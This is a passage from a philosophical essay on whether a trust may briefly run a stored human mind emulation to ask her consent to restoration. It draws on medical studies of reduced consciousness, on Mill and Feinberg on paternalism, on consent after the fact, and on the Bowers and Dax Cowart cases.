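2. They add emotions and sensations, including pain, that end in a "black box". Instruments confirm that the feelings are real, but there is no self to feel them.
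3. They add the person's memories and patterns of thought, which she calls the identity module.
4. They build a "consciousness bridge" between the modules. When it first connects them, there is a sentient subject.

An ethics board would approve the bridge in stages, starting with a small part of each module for a brief time. Rothblatt compares this to drug trials, which start with a very small dose. If the equipment indicated a serious problem, developers would quickly put the mindclone into "sleep-mode".

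These precautions could well prevent a terrible first waking, but they don't supply Marta's consent. The comparison with drug trials fails here because the healthy volunteer who takes the first small dose has agreed to it.

The order also depends on feelings being harmless when there is no self to have them. Rothblatt, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that pain can "hurt like hell" in a being without an organised self and still not make it suffer, and she extends this to most animals. Many people who have lived with an injured dog would disagree. If they are right, the harm could begin at the second stage, before any board has to approve the bridge.

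A stored mind may also be harder to divide into parts than a mindclone built from diaries and recordings. The mindclone's developer can perhaps write its reasoning and its emotions as separate programs, but the trust would have to cut those modules out of a brain scan, where the same neurons may take part in several functions. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compared the first conscious machines to human infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have mental deficits. He was worried about deficits that come from immature technology, whereas a partial run of Marta would impose them on purpose.

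### Turning down pain and fear

A custodian could instead run the whole mind and reduce whatever is likely to cause it pain. The philosopher Anders Sandberg suggested this for emulated laboratory animals in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He said that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, so researchers should assume that an emulated animal might be as sentient as a real one. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. A virtual painkiller would presumably imitate a drug's effect on the emulated brain, so an operator could change the dose or withdraw it. Leaving out a whole system is cruder and might remove more than pain.

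Giving Marta a virtual painkiller seems easy to defend. She was dying of cancer when the laboratory scanned her and might wake up in pain. Patients on painkillers make valid decisions every day, and a simulated drug might block pain without the drowsiness a real one causes. Her opinion of revival is also unlikely to depend on whether she is in pain when she gives it.

Fear is harder, because it may be part of her answer. Some of the best evidence comes from a woman known as S.M., who lost her amygdala on both sides to a rare disease. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that snakes, spiders, horror films and a haunted house did not frighten her. For years she had told the researchers that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but in a pet shop she held one for several minutes and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. She still had her opinion of snakes but didn't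 act on it. With her fear removed, Marta might say that she had always dreaded waking in a machine, and then cheerfully accept the offer. The trust would have to decide whether to treat her stated dread or her acceptance as her answer.

Disabling the amygdala might not even keep her calm. In 2013 Feinstein's group reported that S.M. and two other patients with the same damage all panicked after inhaling air high in carbon dioxide. A mind that woke without the usual signals from its lungs might panic too.

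There is still a case for calming Marta. Terror in the first seconds after waking somewhere strange isn't a considered view about living again, and a terrified person may refuse anything. But a long-standing dread of being in a stranger's power is a reasonable judgment about her situation. If an operator removed it, Marta would be answering without one of her reasons. The panic and the dread may depend on the same circuits, so it may be impossible to remove the panic and keep the dread. Hospitals avoid a milder form of this problem by asking for consent before they give a sedative.

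How far the trust can rely on Marta's answer also depends on what the answer is. If she refuses with her fear turned down, her refusal is strong evidence, because fear is the emotion most likely to make her refuse. If she accepts, the missing fear may explain it. The opposite would be true if the operator had dampened her hope or curiosity. A custodian who wanted a yes could get one more easily by adjusting her emotions than by rewording the question, so someone other than the custodian should choose the settings before anyone hears an answer.

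### The four abilities

The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed the scheme doctors usually use to judge the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity. A partial run with all four abilities might be able to consent.

Expressing a choice needs the least. Marta would need one signal that she can control and the trust can interpret, such as a word, a blink or a pattern of activity. She would also have to keep giving the same answer long enough for someone to act on it.

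Understanding the offer requires language, general knowledge and enough short-term memory to hold it in mind. Marta would have to take in what year it is, whether she would have a body, and which of her relatives are alive. AI models can already explain an offer like this accurately, and people disagree about whether those models experience anything. So understanding in this narrow sense may not require a conscious subject.

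Appreciation requires more of Marta's mind to be running. Some people paralysed on one side by a stroke can explain what paralysis is but insist that their own arm works normally. They understand the condition but don't appreciate that they have it. Marta would have to appreciate that she is the person in the file, that she has died, and that the life on offer would be hers. This seems to require a sense of self and memories of her own life, which are the things a custodian would weaken to keep her from being fully present.

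Reasoning appears to depend on emotion, though it may seem the least emotional of the four. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient with damage to the lower front part of the brain, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions. Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, and the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each without choosing. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once. A Marta without emotions might go through the arguments about revival just as thoroughly, and then accept whatever the trust suggested.

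If the custodian leaves out Marta's sense of self, personal memories and emotions, he may avoid running a conscious person, but what remains can't appreciate the offer or weigh it as she would. If he includes them, the running mind may well be able to consent, but only because he has woken Marta.

These abilities might not require consciousness. Perhaps a system could represent itself as Marta, weigh the offer by her values and choose, without anyone experiencing anything. Its answer might be exactly what she would have said, but it would only be a prediction, and Marta wouldn't have agreed to anything.

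A more promising reply is that consciousness comes in degrees, as the four abilities do. A drowsy, slightly detached Marta might understand enough to refuse, and might mind being there less than if she were fully awake. That wouldn't satisfy her if she had ruled out every run, but it could wrong her less. Doctors have some evidence about what people in reduced states of consciousness can answer.

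### Answers from people who are not fully awake

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported a study of 54 patients with severe brain injuries who had been diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. They asked each patient, inside a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then moving around a familiar place, because the two tasks activate different parts of the brain. Five patients produced the right activity. The researchers then asked one of them, a man diagnosed as vegetative, six questions, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and had him use one task for yes and the other for no. He answered five correctly, and his brain showed no clear response to the other.

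This shows that a person can answer with almost no means of expression. It isn't evidence that someone could answer with almost no mind, because the man had to follow the question, remember a fact about his family, recall which task meant yes and keep imagining it. His case suggests that a custodian could remove Marta's voice and body and still get an answer, but the part of her that gave it might be as conscious as anyone.

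Silence from a partial run of Marta would be even less informative, because the custodian couldn't conclude from it that nobody was there. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a study of 353 patients with brain injuries. Of the 241 who made no visible response to commands, 60, or 25 percent, responded on brain imaging or on EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. Of the 112 who could visibly follow commands, only 38 percent responded on the same tests, so the tests missed most of the people known to be able to respond. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg warned that emulations might "have existences not worth experiencing or be unable to express" their wishes.

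Anaesthesia comes closer to what the custodian wants, because it reduces consciousness itself. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they couldn't move even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving this drug, so that the hand can still move, and then asks the patient to squeeze. Robert Sanders and colleagues tried this with 260 patients just after a breathing tube had gone in, and reported in 2017 that 12, or 4.6 percent, squeezed on request. Five of the 12 used a second squeeze to signal pain. In a later study of 338 younger adults, 11 percent responded.

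Patients who respond usually remember nothing afterwards, and they seldom move the hand unless somebody asks. The anaesthetist Jaideep Pandit has suggested that some are in an in-between state, aware of the operation but not bothered by it. If he's right, something like the drowsy, detached Marta may be possible. But the five patients in pain show that a person can be too sedated to remember anything and still suffer, so a custodian can't assume a weakened run is harmless just because Marta wouldn't remember it. A patient can answer "Are you in pain?" with a squeeze of the hand, but nobody would accept a squeeze as consent to another operation, let alone to being restored.

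Doctors can also put half a brain to sleep for a few minutes. In the Wada test, which some hospitals use before epilepsy surgery, they inject a short-acting anaesthetic into an artery that supplies one hemisphere, so the patient has to rely on the other. Julian Keenan and colleagues used the test in 2001 to study self-recognition in five patients. While one hemisphere was asleep, they showed the patient a picture that blended the patient's own face with a famous person's. Afterwards they asked which of the two faces the picture had shown. All five patients chose their own face when the left hemisphere had been asleep, but four chose the famous face when the right had been.

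This study had only five patients, and it tested memory for a face rather than a preference. It still gives some reason to think that a person can be awake and looking at a picture of herself while the part of her brain that would recognise it as her is inactive. If Marta were asked about revival in that state, she might give a sensible opinion about the woman in the file without realising that she was that woman.

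A case from 1977 suggests that part of a brain can also want something different from the rest. Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga studied a teenage boy, P.S., after surgeons had cut the main connection between his hemispheres to treat his epilepsy. When the researchers asked him aloud what job he wanted, he said he would be a draughtsman. When they presented the question so that only his right hemisphere could read it, his left hand picked out letters that spelled "automobile race". Both were reasonable ambitions for a boy his age. If a partial run of Marta's right hemisphere answered yes and one of her left answered no, the trust would have no good grounds for choosing between them. Neither run would include whatever happens when the two hemispheres settle a disagreement.

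### Tests that may harm the person they are about

Researchers who want to know whether emulations are conscious have a problem much like the custodian's. Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require a human emulation whom researchers can ask, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" If it is in pain, the researchers will have created someone who suffers in order to learn whether software can. He thinks reasoning alone won't settle the matter and that "we have to build these systems". He also pointed out a smaller version of the problem. Emulated animals might one day replace laboratory animals, but making an accurate emulation will probably require experiments on them first.

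It isn't clear how much the answer would prove, since any accurate emulation of a person would say that it was conscious. Even so, the researchers have one advantage over the trust, which can't learn what Marta wants from a volunteer. They could get evidence about emulations in general from a single volunteer who agreed beforehand, and nobody else would have to take the risk.

Volunteers could help the trust find out whether its equipment reproduces people accurately, which it must know before it relies on anything she says. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating an emulation, and that nobody can yet reliably infer how neurons function from their structure. They want emulations tested on how they behave in a body and respond to deliberate disturbances, as well as on how well they predict brain activity.

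Some checks don't need a person. For its Brain Emulation Challenge, the Carboncopies Foundation is generating synthetic brains whose workings are fully known, so that researchers can try to reconstruct them and see where the reconstructions go wrong. Other checks need only the statistics of neural firing. Linssen and Koene describe how neurons can fire together artificially when an emulation's time steps are too large, an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. An engineer could detect this by running the same piece of tissue with two step sizes and comparing the firing, without understanding what the activity means.

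Checking that the result is Marta takes more work. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the match between the emulation and the original person. They would measure it with a battery of tests of abilities such as memory, language, planning and social understanding, including questions about personal memories. A good score means a close match, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They suggest giving the first battery straight after the upload, because the person's needs and goals may soon shift in response to such a drastic change. But the comparison requires results from the original, and nobody tested Marta before her scan. The trust could check only what other people know about her, such as her sister's name or how well she played the piano. Most of the tests would also require her to be awake.

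Linssen and Koene say that even a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient. They note that if software misses connections while tracing neurons, the lost memories could look like amnesia. If the missing connections held Marta's memory of a conversation in which she decided never to come back, she could pass every test, understand the offer perfectly and sincerely say yes. The trust could learn from trials on volunteers how often its software makes such mistakes, but not whether it had made one with her.

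## Whether waking someone briefly to ask can be justified

Marta can hear the offer, ask about her brother and bargain over a body only if the trust wakes her. Any method short of waking her gives the trust only evidence of what she would say, and much of that evidence is poor. A consultation run of perhaps ten minutes would let her answer for herself.

In the earlier example of a thousand stored minds, 800 people would accept restoration and the proxy model got 200 answers wrong. Suppose 50 of those who would refuse restoration also object to being run at all. If the trust wakes everyone for ten minutes and they all say what they really want, it gets every answer right, but it runs 50 people who would have refused even that.

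One of the fifty could reply that other people's gains don't make up for what the trust did to her. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because sixteen others would be glad of the same operation. But the surgeon knows which patient is unwilling, while the trust doesn't know and would wake each person for her own sake, to find out what she wants. Philosophers have long defended something similar, which is stopping a man from crossing an unsafe bridge to find out whether he knows the danger.

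### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill thought that society may coerce a competent adult only to protect other people. In *On Liberty* (1859), he considered a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill held that anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge was merely risky, Mill allowed only a warning, since only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. He made exceptions for children, the delirious and people too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

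Joel Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, turned the example into a general rule. The state may stop people from harming themselves if their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or if "temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary or not". The officer doesn't know whether the walker wants to fall, so he holds him, tells him about the bridge, and lets go if he still wants to cross. Feinberg also imagines a drunk and badly informed man who agrees to a dangerous proposal. Other people may delay the deal overnight to check whether the choice is his. If he agrees again in the morning, sober and informed, they must let him go ahead, even if they think the choice is unwise.

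Feinberg mentions a stricter view that nobody may interfere with a dangerous choice, even just to find out how voluntary it is. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism*, reads Mill as banning paternalism altogether and calls Feinberg's formula "a very severe hedging" of that ban.

If Feinberg is right, there is a good argument for a consultation run. It would interfere with Marta only for as long as it took to learn her wishes, and the trust would then have to do as she said.

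Marta's case differs from that of Mill's walker because she is safe and doing nothing, while he is already doing something that is about to kill him. In Feinberg's example of the drunk, other people delay something that a second person is about to do to him. Only the trust is about to do anything to Marta. If the rule is to delay everything until her real choice is known, the trust can follow it by leaving her file on the disk.

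Unlike the drunk, who will be sober by morning, Marta can't tell the trust anything unless somebody runs her. If the trust waits for her answer without running her, it has in effect decided against restoration, even if she would have wanted it. This is the best remaining reason for waking her, but it depends on the value of the life she might be missing, whereas Mill's officer acts to prevent an accident.

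The officer can also safely assume that hardly anybody wants to fall through a bridge. Feinberg doubts that we can assume anything similar about suicide, because people's reasons for it vary so much. He allows others to detain a suicidal person and ask questions because death is so grave and can't be reversed. Unlike storage, erasing the file can't be reversed either, so a custodian who is about to erase it on a nephew's word that his aunt would have wanted it has a better case for asking her first than one who could leave the file for another decade. But the nephew may be right, and an aunt who wanted the file erased may have been just as anxious that nobody should run it.

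The bridge example also depends on the officer's interference being slight. Most people would accept a hand on the arm for the sake of a warning. But someone who dreads waking in a machine would find ten minutes there much worse, and the trust would have to put her through that to ask whether she dreads it.

Feinberg's discussion of unconscious accident victims may help the trust more than the bridge does. Suppose the law requires people to take them to hospital. Well over 99 percent of them want to live, and a few would have preferred to die. Feinberg doesn't consider the rule paternalistic even towards those few, since its purpose is to let people have what they want. The trust could similarly defend a policy of waking everyone to ask, if it had good reason to think very few would object.

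He attaches a condition to this kind of defence when he discusses food safety laws, which stop a few customers from buying impure food cheaply. If an obvious alternative would suit both those customers and the majority at a tolerable cost, it becomes more plausible that the law is meant to force the few to be prudent. A storage company has such an alternative, since it can ask each customer the waking question before the scan. Marta's trust has some excuse if nobody had thought of the question when she signed her contract.

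### The hunter whom doctors woke to decide

Doctors in Indiana once did something close to a consultation run. In November 2013 Tim Bowers, a newly married 32-year-old, fell 16 feet from a tree while hunting deer. The fall crushed three vertebrae in his neck and paralysed him from the shoulders down but didn't injure his brain. According to CBS News' *Paralyzed hunter chooses to be taken off life support*, doctors thought he might never breathe on his own again. Surgery could at best have let him sit up.

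His family asked whether the doctors could bring him out of sedation, tell him his prognosis and let him decide, and the doctors agreed. His sister, Jenny Shultz, was an intensive care nurse who had seen such decisions tear families apart. She recalled that they asked him, "Do you want this?", and he shook his head emphatically, unable to speak because of the breathing tube. She explained that nobody knew how long he would live without it, and asked whether he would want it back if he struggled. He shook his head again. The doctors asked him the same questions, got the same answers and took the tube out. His family and friends prayed and sang around him, and he told them that he loved them and was ready. He died about five hours after the tube was removed, the day after his fall.

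The bioethicist Arthur Caplan told CBS News that competent adults in every US state may refuse even life-saving treatment. He was less sure that Bowers, who had just woken up attached to machines, was in the right state of mind to decide. Caplan had seen burn and car crash victims who asked to die and then changed their minds as they adapted. He would have preferred to give Bowers more time, though he granted that not everyone adjusts. He was somewhat reassured that Bowers had told his wife before the accident that he never wanted to spend his life in a wheelchair, which was consistent with his answer in hospital.

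Tim Gilmer, in *Bully Pulpit*, was much more critical. He edited a magazine for wheelchair users and was in his forty-eighth year with a spinal cord injury. He doubted that anyone could understand life with such an injury minutes after coming out of sedation, and pointed out that a nurse in intensive care sees newly injured patients and may never meet the ones who go on to live well. He also objected to the waking itself, asking why the hospital had been in such a hurry to force a sedated man to wake up and decide.

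The comparison with Marta looks like this:

| | Tim Bowers | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Last awake | The day before | Forty years ago |
| How to ask | Stop the sedation | Run her mind |
| If nobody asks | Relatives and doctors must decide about the ventilator | Her file stays as it is |
| Earlier statements | Told his wife he didn't want life in a wheelchair | None that anyone knows of |
| After a no | He dies | The run ends and the file remains |

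Nobody needed Bowers's permission to wake him. People who go to hospital generally expect to wake up there, and his life was still going on under sedation. The doctors also had to make a decision soon, and under *Re F* they would have been limited to what was necessary until he could answer. His case shows the value of asking a person directly when waking him is ordinary, but it gives much less support to waking someone who may have wanted never to wake again.

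Caplan's worry about timing applies to Marta too, and how long a mind needs before it can decide is a question about how to conduct the run. His burn patients changed their minds by living with their injuries. Marta could adapt to life as software only by living it, so a run long enough for her to adjust might already count as the life she was deciding about. But a hasty refusal would harm her less than it could have harmed Bowers. If new evidence suggested that she had misunderstood the offer, somebody could still restore her, unless she had also asked the trust to erase the file.

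His remark about consistency is less helpful to the trust. An earlier statement makes a sudden answer easier to believe, but a custodian who has one has less need to wake anybody. Marta left nothing to compare her answer with, so the trust would have to rely entirely on what she said in those ten minutes.

### What ending the run does

Suppose the trust wakes Marta, she listens to the offer and says no, and the technicians stop the run. She has been awake for ten minutes, and her file has no record of that time.

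In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, an AI person who pays for a backup every year. She dies in a parachuting accident and a week later is restored in a new body from a five-month-old backup. It seems to her that she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She will have to retake her knitting course, but Schwitzgebel thinks this is so unlike ordinary death that it deserves a different word. If the backup were ten years old, she would have lost much more. If it dated from when she was five, the new Shriya would be nothing like the old one, and losing the old one would be much more like a death. He suggests that death would be a matter of degree for beings like her.

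By that measure Marta loses very little, since many people lose more than ten minutes of memory to a sedative before a minor operation. But Shriya, like the sedated patient, carries on afterwards and can find out what she missed. If Marta says no and the trust respects her answer, her experience ends when the run does, as it did for Bowers.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which emulations of human beings do most of the work. Many of them would be what he calls spurs, copies made for a task lasting a few hours and then ended. Hanson expects these workers to see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon. That seems reasonable, because the worker who agreed to make the copy is still there the next day. People who couldn't bear the arrangement would presumably avoid that kind of work. Marta's situation is different because no other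 copy of her is running while the trust questions her, and she never agreed to the arrangement.

How ending the run affects her depends heavily on her answer. If she accepts, the run can continue and she loses nothing. If she firmly refuses, she dies in the sense that Bowers did, at her own request. The decision is harder if she doesn't want a life as software but finds, now that she is awake, that she doesn't want to stop either. People can think a long life pointless and still be terrified of dying in the next minute. If the trust sticks to its ten minutes, it ends a conscious person who is asking it not to. If it waits until she is ready, she may never be, and the consultation will have become a restoration she didn't choose. A custodian who isn't prepared to support her for as long as she wants to continue should not wake her.

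The time limit may also distort Marta's answer. If she knows she will stop existing within minutes unless she says yes, she may say yes out of fear.

The trust could soften this by saving her state at the end of the run. If somebody later woke her from the new snapshot, she would remember the conversation, so if she was undecided, the end of the run would be more like a pause than a death. She might not want another snapshot of herself to exist if she had refused restoration, so the trust should ask her before making one.

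None of this affects an objection to being run. Someone who dreaded those ten minutes has still lived through them, even if the memory is erased afterwards.

### Approval after the fact

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), Eric Chwang argues that consent given after an action, as in the deferred-consent trials, can make the action permissible, much as prior consent can. If so, the trust could wake Marta without her permission and get it a few minutes later.

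Critics call consent after the fact incoherent because people can consent only to what is happening or will happen. Chwang replies that consent at any time comes down to not minding, by which he means giving up the right to complain or demand compensation, and people can do that after the event. For example, a graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked his permission only afterward. He had never wished for the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so.

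Being glad of an outcome is different from not minding how it came about. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad of how things turned out and still expect him to pay for the bag. Marta could love her new life and still think the trust had no right to wake her, or she could turn down restoration and not mind that somebody had asked. Her answer about restoration therefore doesn't settle whether she approves of the consultation run, and the trust would have to ask her about that separately.

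Another objection is that the approval may never arrive. If lightning struck the trust's computers before Marta could answer, whether it was right to wake her would seem to have depended on luck. Chwang points out that earlier consent can fail through bad luck too, as when somebody tricks a surgeon into believing a patient has agreed. Luck can undermine both earlier and later consent if an act's rightness depends on the actual facts, but neither if it depends on what the agent could reasonably expect. Chwang thinks an officer could predict the approval of Mill's walker fairly accurately.

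This is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't help the trust much. If the justification depends on whether each person actually approves, the trust wrongs all fifty objectors it wakes. If it depends on what the trust could reasonably expect, the trust must know beforehand that approval is very likely, and its only evidence is surveys and predictions. Chwang accepts that approval may often be too uncertain to rely on. Refusal rates varied widely even in the medical trials, where patients had at least expected somebody to treat them.

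Critics also worry about brainwashing, since a mad scientist could do anything to people and then make them approve of it. Chwang answers that brainwashing ruins consent whenever it happens, because it bypasses the person's own reasoning. If an officer pulls a man back from a bridge, the man still makes up his own mind about it afterwards. Marta could too if she were unaltered, but her approval would be suspect if an operator had turned down her fear.

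The most serious objection concerns a man who forces sex on women who refuse, confident that they will approve afterwards. Chwang suggests that the example is misleading because people tend to imagine that the women will be glad, not just that they won't mind. But he grants for the sake of argument that the man should not proceed. His explanation is that when something as intimate as sex is at stake, a refusal at one time can outweigh consent at another. This also explains why a woman's consent yesterday does not permit sex today if she now refuses.

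Running someone's mind seems at least as intimate. So if Chwang's explanation is right, a custodian can't justify overriding a directive against any run by predicting that the person will forgive him once she is awake. Her earlier refusal would outweigh her forgiveness even if she gave it. And if she still objects when she wakes, she has given no approval of any kind, even if the trust was right that most people in her position would have approved.

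### The Catholic witness

In Richard K. Morgan's novel *Altered Carbon* (2002), set in the twenty-fifth century, people carry an implant called a stack that records their minds, and technicians can load the recording into a new body. Catholics refuse to come back this way. A police lieutenant, Kristin Ortega, describes a test case before the UN Court, known as Resolution 653. A Catholic in storage is a "pivotal witness", and prosecutors want to subpoena her. The Vatican objects that she is "already dead and in the hands of God" and calls the plan blasphemy.

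Catholic Stand's *Bodies as Commodities in Altered Carbon* explains that the state in the novel requires everyone to have a stack but doesn't force Catholics to return against their conscience. Unlike the file Marta paid for, the witness's file is therefore no evidence that she wanted another life. Refusing to return also puts Catholics in danger, because murderers know that Catholic victims won't come back to testify.

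Suppose the witness was murdered herself and knows who did it. The prosecutors need her for an hour and do not want to restore her. The judge, uneasy about a subpoena, proposes to wake her for one minute and ask only whether she is willing to testify. This makes no concession to her, though many people would think it much more respectful. She objects to being woken, and the judge would wake her before asking for her agreement.

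If the witness was right about death, the woman who wakes is someone else, and the court will have created a person who has the witness's memories and faith and believes that she ought not to exist. If the witness was wrong, the woman who wakes is the witness herself, and the court has woken her knowing that she refused.

The witness might well testify once she is awake, since it would be too late to prevent the waking and she may want her murderer in prison. Her testimony wouldn't mean that she approved of being woken, though the prosecutors could claim it did. A doctor who treats a fellow hostage hasn't agreed to the kidnapping, and the witness would likewise be making the best of something that others had forced on her.

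The television adaptation differs from the novel here. According to TheWrap's *'Altered Carbon' Explainer*, its believers think that reviving one of them essentially condemns that person to Hell, so they have code added to their stacks to prevent it. Someone with that belief would regard a one-minute run as an eternal harm. The code works like a directive that a custodian can't ignore or reinterpret. A real customer who was storing her file only in the hope that someone would one day repair her brain could ask for a similar lock. Marta's file has no lock, but if her contract never offered her one, the trust can't take its absence as a sign that she was willing to wake.

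## Conducting the consultation and judging the answer

If a custodian decides that a consultation run is justified, what Marta's answer is worth will depend on how he conducts it. Nobody has ever questioned a stored mind, so the best guide is what doctors and patients have learned about waking to bad news and a decision. A careful run would go in this order:

1. Someone independent of the custodian authorises the run.
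2. The custodian plans a single run and records all of it.
3. Marta wakes somewhere calm.
4. The interviewer asks whether she wants the conversation to continue.
5. If she does, the interviewer tells her what she needs to know in order to choose.
6. An assessor checks that she is able to decide.
7. The interviewer asks whether she wants restoration.
8. The run continues or ends under a rule that the custodian can't change once it has begun.

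### Before she wakes

The trust shouldn't authorise its own run, because it may want to try out its equipment and may prefer one answer. A court or an ethics panel can't consent for Marta, but it can check that the trust has searched for a directive, tested its machines with volunteers, and set aside enough money to keep her running if she says yes. Panels cause delay, but delay doesn't harm a secure file. The greater worry is that a panel picked by the trust would approve anything.

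Marta also needs an advocate who doesn't work for the trust. The best-known argument for this comes from Dax Cowart, who was burned over about two-thirds of his body in a propane explosion in 1973 and lost his sight and most of his fingers. For more than a year, doctors treated him despite his demands that they stop and let him die. Cowart, by then a lawyer, discussed the case with the law professor Robert Burt before an audience in 1996 (*Confronting Death*). He recalled asking staff to take him to a telephone so that he could find a lawyer. They told him that burn patients couldn't leave the ward and that only staff could use the phone at the nurses' station. He concluded that a right to refuse is hard to enforce without somebody at the hospital who has the power to act for the patient. Marta would be even more isolated, since everything she saw and heard would pass through the trust's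 equipment. Her advocate should be able to speak to her privately and stop the run if she asks.

The recording should cover the whole run, including every question and every setting that affects her mood, so that others can check whether the interviewer steered her toward an answer. Few people would want strangers to watch them learn that they have died, and Marta can't agree to it beforehand. The panel could keep the recording sealed unless somebody disputes her answer. If she asks the panel to destroy it, a short entry with the date, the questions and the answer should still be kept, because otherwise a custodian could hide that a run took place.

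In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) describes what he would want if he lived as software: a virtual home whose details he controlled, a choice about whether and how to hear other people, and the ability to pause himself. For the consultation, Marta could wake in a similar setting, a quiet room with a window and a switch that stops everything.

The room shouldn't be much nicer than the life on offer. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a 2025 study of ventilated patients with spinal cord injuries, suggests that these patients may judge their quality of life by their immediate circumstances. If Marta did the same, a pleasant room could lead her to agree to a life in much worse conditions.

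### Whether to go on talking

The interviewer's opening could take less than a minute. He tells Marta that she died, that forty years have passed, that her file is being run to ask her a question, and that she can stop at any time. Then he asks whether she wants to continue. Someone who objects to being run can stop almost at once, and anyone who continues has agreed to the rest of the conversation.

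The drawback is that she has to answer before she understands much. She might refuse out of shock, or stay out of politeness. He must also tell her that stopping would end her experience, because she might think it was like hanging up a telephone. Telling her may frighten her into staying, but otherwise she could end her own run without knowing it.

A no at this point is also ambiguous. Some people would consent to restoration but hate an interview about it, so the interviewer should check whether she wants to end the interview or to stop running. If she can't say, he could offer to save her state and pause her, but he should tell her who will decide when to resume her.

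### Telling her enough to choose

Marta needs to know about her relatives and any body on offer. She also needs to know who owns the machine, who pays for it, whether she could leave later, and what happens to her file if she refuses.

Studies of severely disabled people suggest that the practical details matter a great deal. *The Impact of Living in a Care Home* quotes people with spinal injuries who came to want to die because of where they lived. One had meant to give life "another good go" after his injury, until the home made him think about suicide. In a 2026 Finnish study, *The quality of life experienced by persons with spinal cord injury*, participants stressed the importance of keeping control over everyday life. An interviewer who told Marta only that her mind would work normally would leave out much of what might decide her answer.

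The interviewer needn't tell Marta everything at once. Burn survivors interviewed for *Qualitative Descriptive Research Investigating Burn Survivors’ Perspectives on Quality of Care Aspects* badly wanted information but recommended giving it gradually, and one thought it had been better not to know everything immediately. Marta could choose the order and take time to absorb her brother's death before hearing about hardware leases. But the interviewer has to tell her any fact that might change her answer before she gives it.

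It would help her to talk to somebody who already lives as an emulation. Burt suggested bringing in people with experience of disability to talk to patients like Cowart, who had told his mother that he would end up selling pencils on a street corner. The trust should tell her that anyone it brings in will have chosen to go on, since the people who refused won't be available.

### Checking capacity before hearing the answer

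The assessor can ask Marta to explain the offer in her own words, say what would happen to her if she refused, and give her reasons. This tests her understanding, appreciation and reasoning, three of the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity. She will show the fourth, expressing a choice, when she answers the main question. The assessment should come before that question, because otherwise a custodian could accept every yes and send only the refusals for assessment. Cowart said that his hospital waited almost a year to call in a psychiatrist, and then did so to have him declared incompetent, not to help him. That psychiatrist and a second one both found him competent.

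The main question should let her answer yes, answer no, or ask for more time. The panel can approve the wording in advance and have the interviewer ask the question twice, once about continuing and once about stopping, to see whether she answers consistently.

If Marta refuses, the interviewer should ask why. Cowart refused an operation on his hands because earlier surgery had been so painful. A medical student who visited every day asked about his reasons, and Cowart agreed after the director of the burn ward promised to control the pain, and did. Marta might likewise refuse because of something the trust could change. But Cowart insisted that a doctor shouldn't have the power to force a long discussion like that on a patient. It seems fair for the interviewer to ask once about her reasons and make one honest offer to address them, but after that he would be bargaining with someone who can't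 leave unless he lets her.

### How long she needs

Burt thought a doctor who hears a refusal should ask about it and even argue with the patient, and that in Cowart's situation this conversation couldn't take place "in ten minutes or one day". He accepted that the doctor must eventually give way, and asked when they would have reached "the end of the day".

Cowart replied, "For me, one hour was an eternity". With pain like his, he would allow no more than a day. Without such pain, he would accept weeks or perhaps months, but not years. He also doubted that doctors would let a patient go before the maximum time was up. That is a good reason to fix the stopping rule in advance and to let Marta leave well before the limit.

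His own life shows why people worry about a quick answer. He told the audience that he was happier than most people, and that he had been wrong to think a life with his injuries wouldn't be worthwhile. It had taken seven years for life to become really worth living, and in that time he twice tried to kill himself. He still answered "a resounding yes" when he asked himself whether, in identical circumstances, he would want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. His main reason for wanting to refuse treatment had been the pain, and his future quality of life had mattered much less.

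Parsi and Winslade, in *Why Dax's Case Still Matters*, consider Dax clearly competent at the time. Gerrek (2018), in *Getting Past Dax*, warns against basing a view of burn care on one patient, and tells the story of Andrea Rubin. In 2014 a fire in her car burned 58 percent of her body, and doctors sedated her for about two months. Her friends begged the doctors to let her die, but her father consented to treatment. She never refused treatment after she woke. She says she would have refused if she could have, and that the doctors would have been wrong to obey her. She believes she couldn't make medical decisions until many weeks after the sedation ended.

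Hutchinson (2023) interviewed Rubin nine years after the fire in the podcast episode *I Would've Let You Die, Too*. Rubin said she was "so happy I'm alive" and that her friends had probably been right about what she would have wanted at the time. She and Cowart had burns of similar extent, and both expected to hate the lives they were facing but came to value them. They disagree about whether an early refusal should count, and being glad afterwards can't settle the question because both of them were. One difference between them is pain, which Rubin thought her nurses did their best to relieve.

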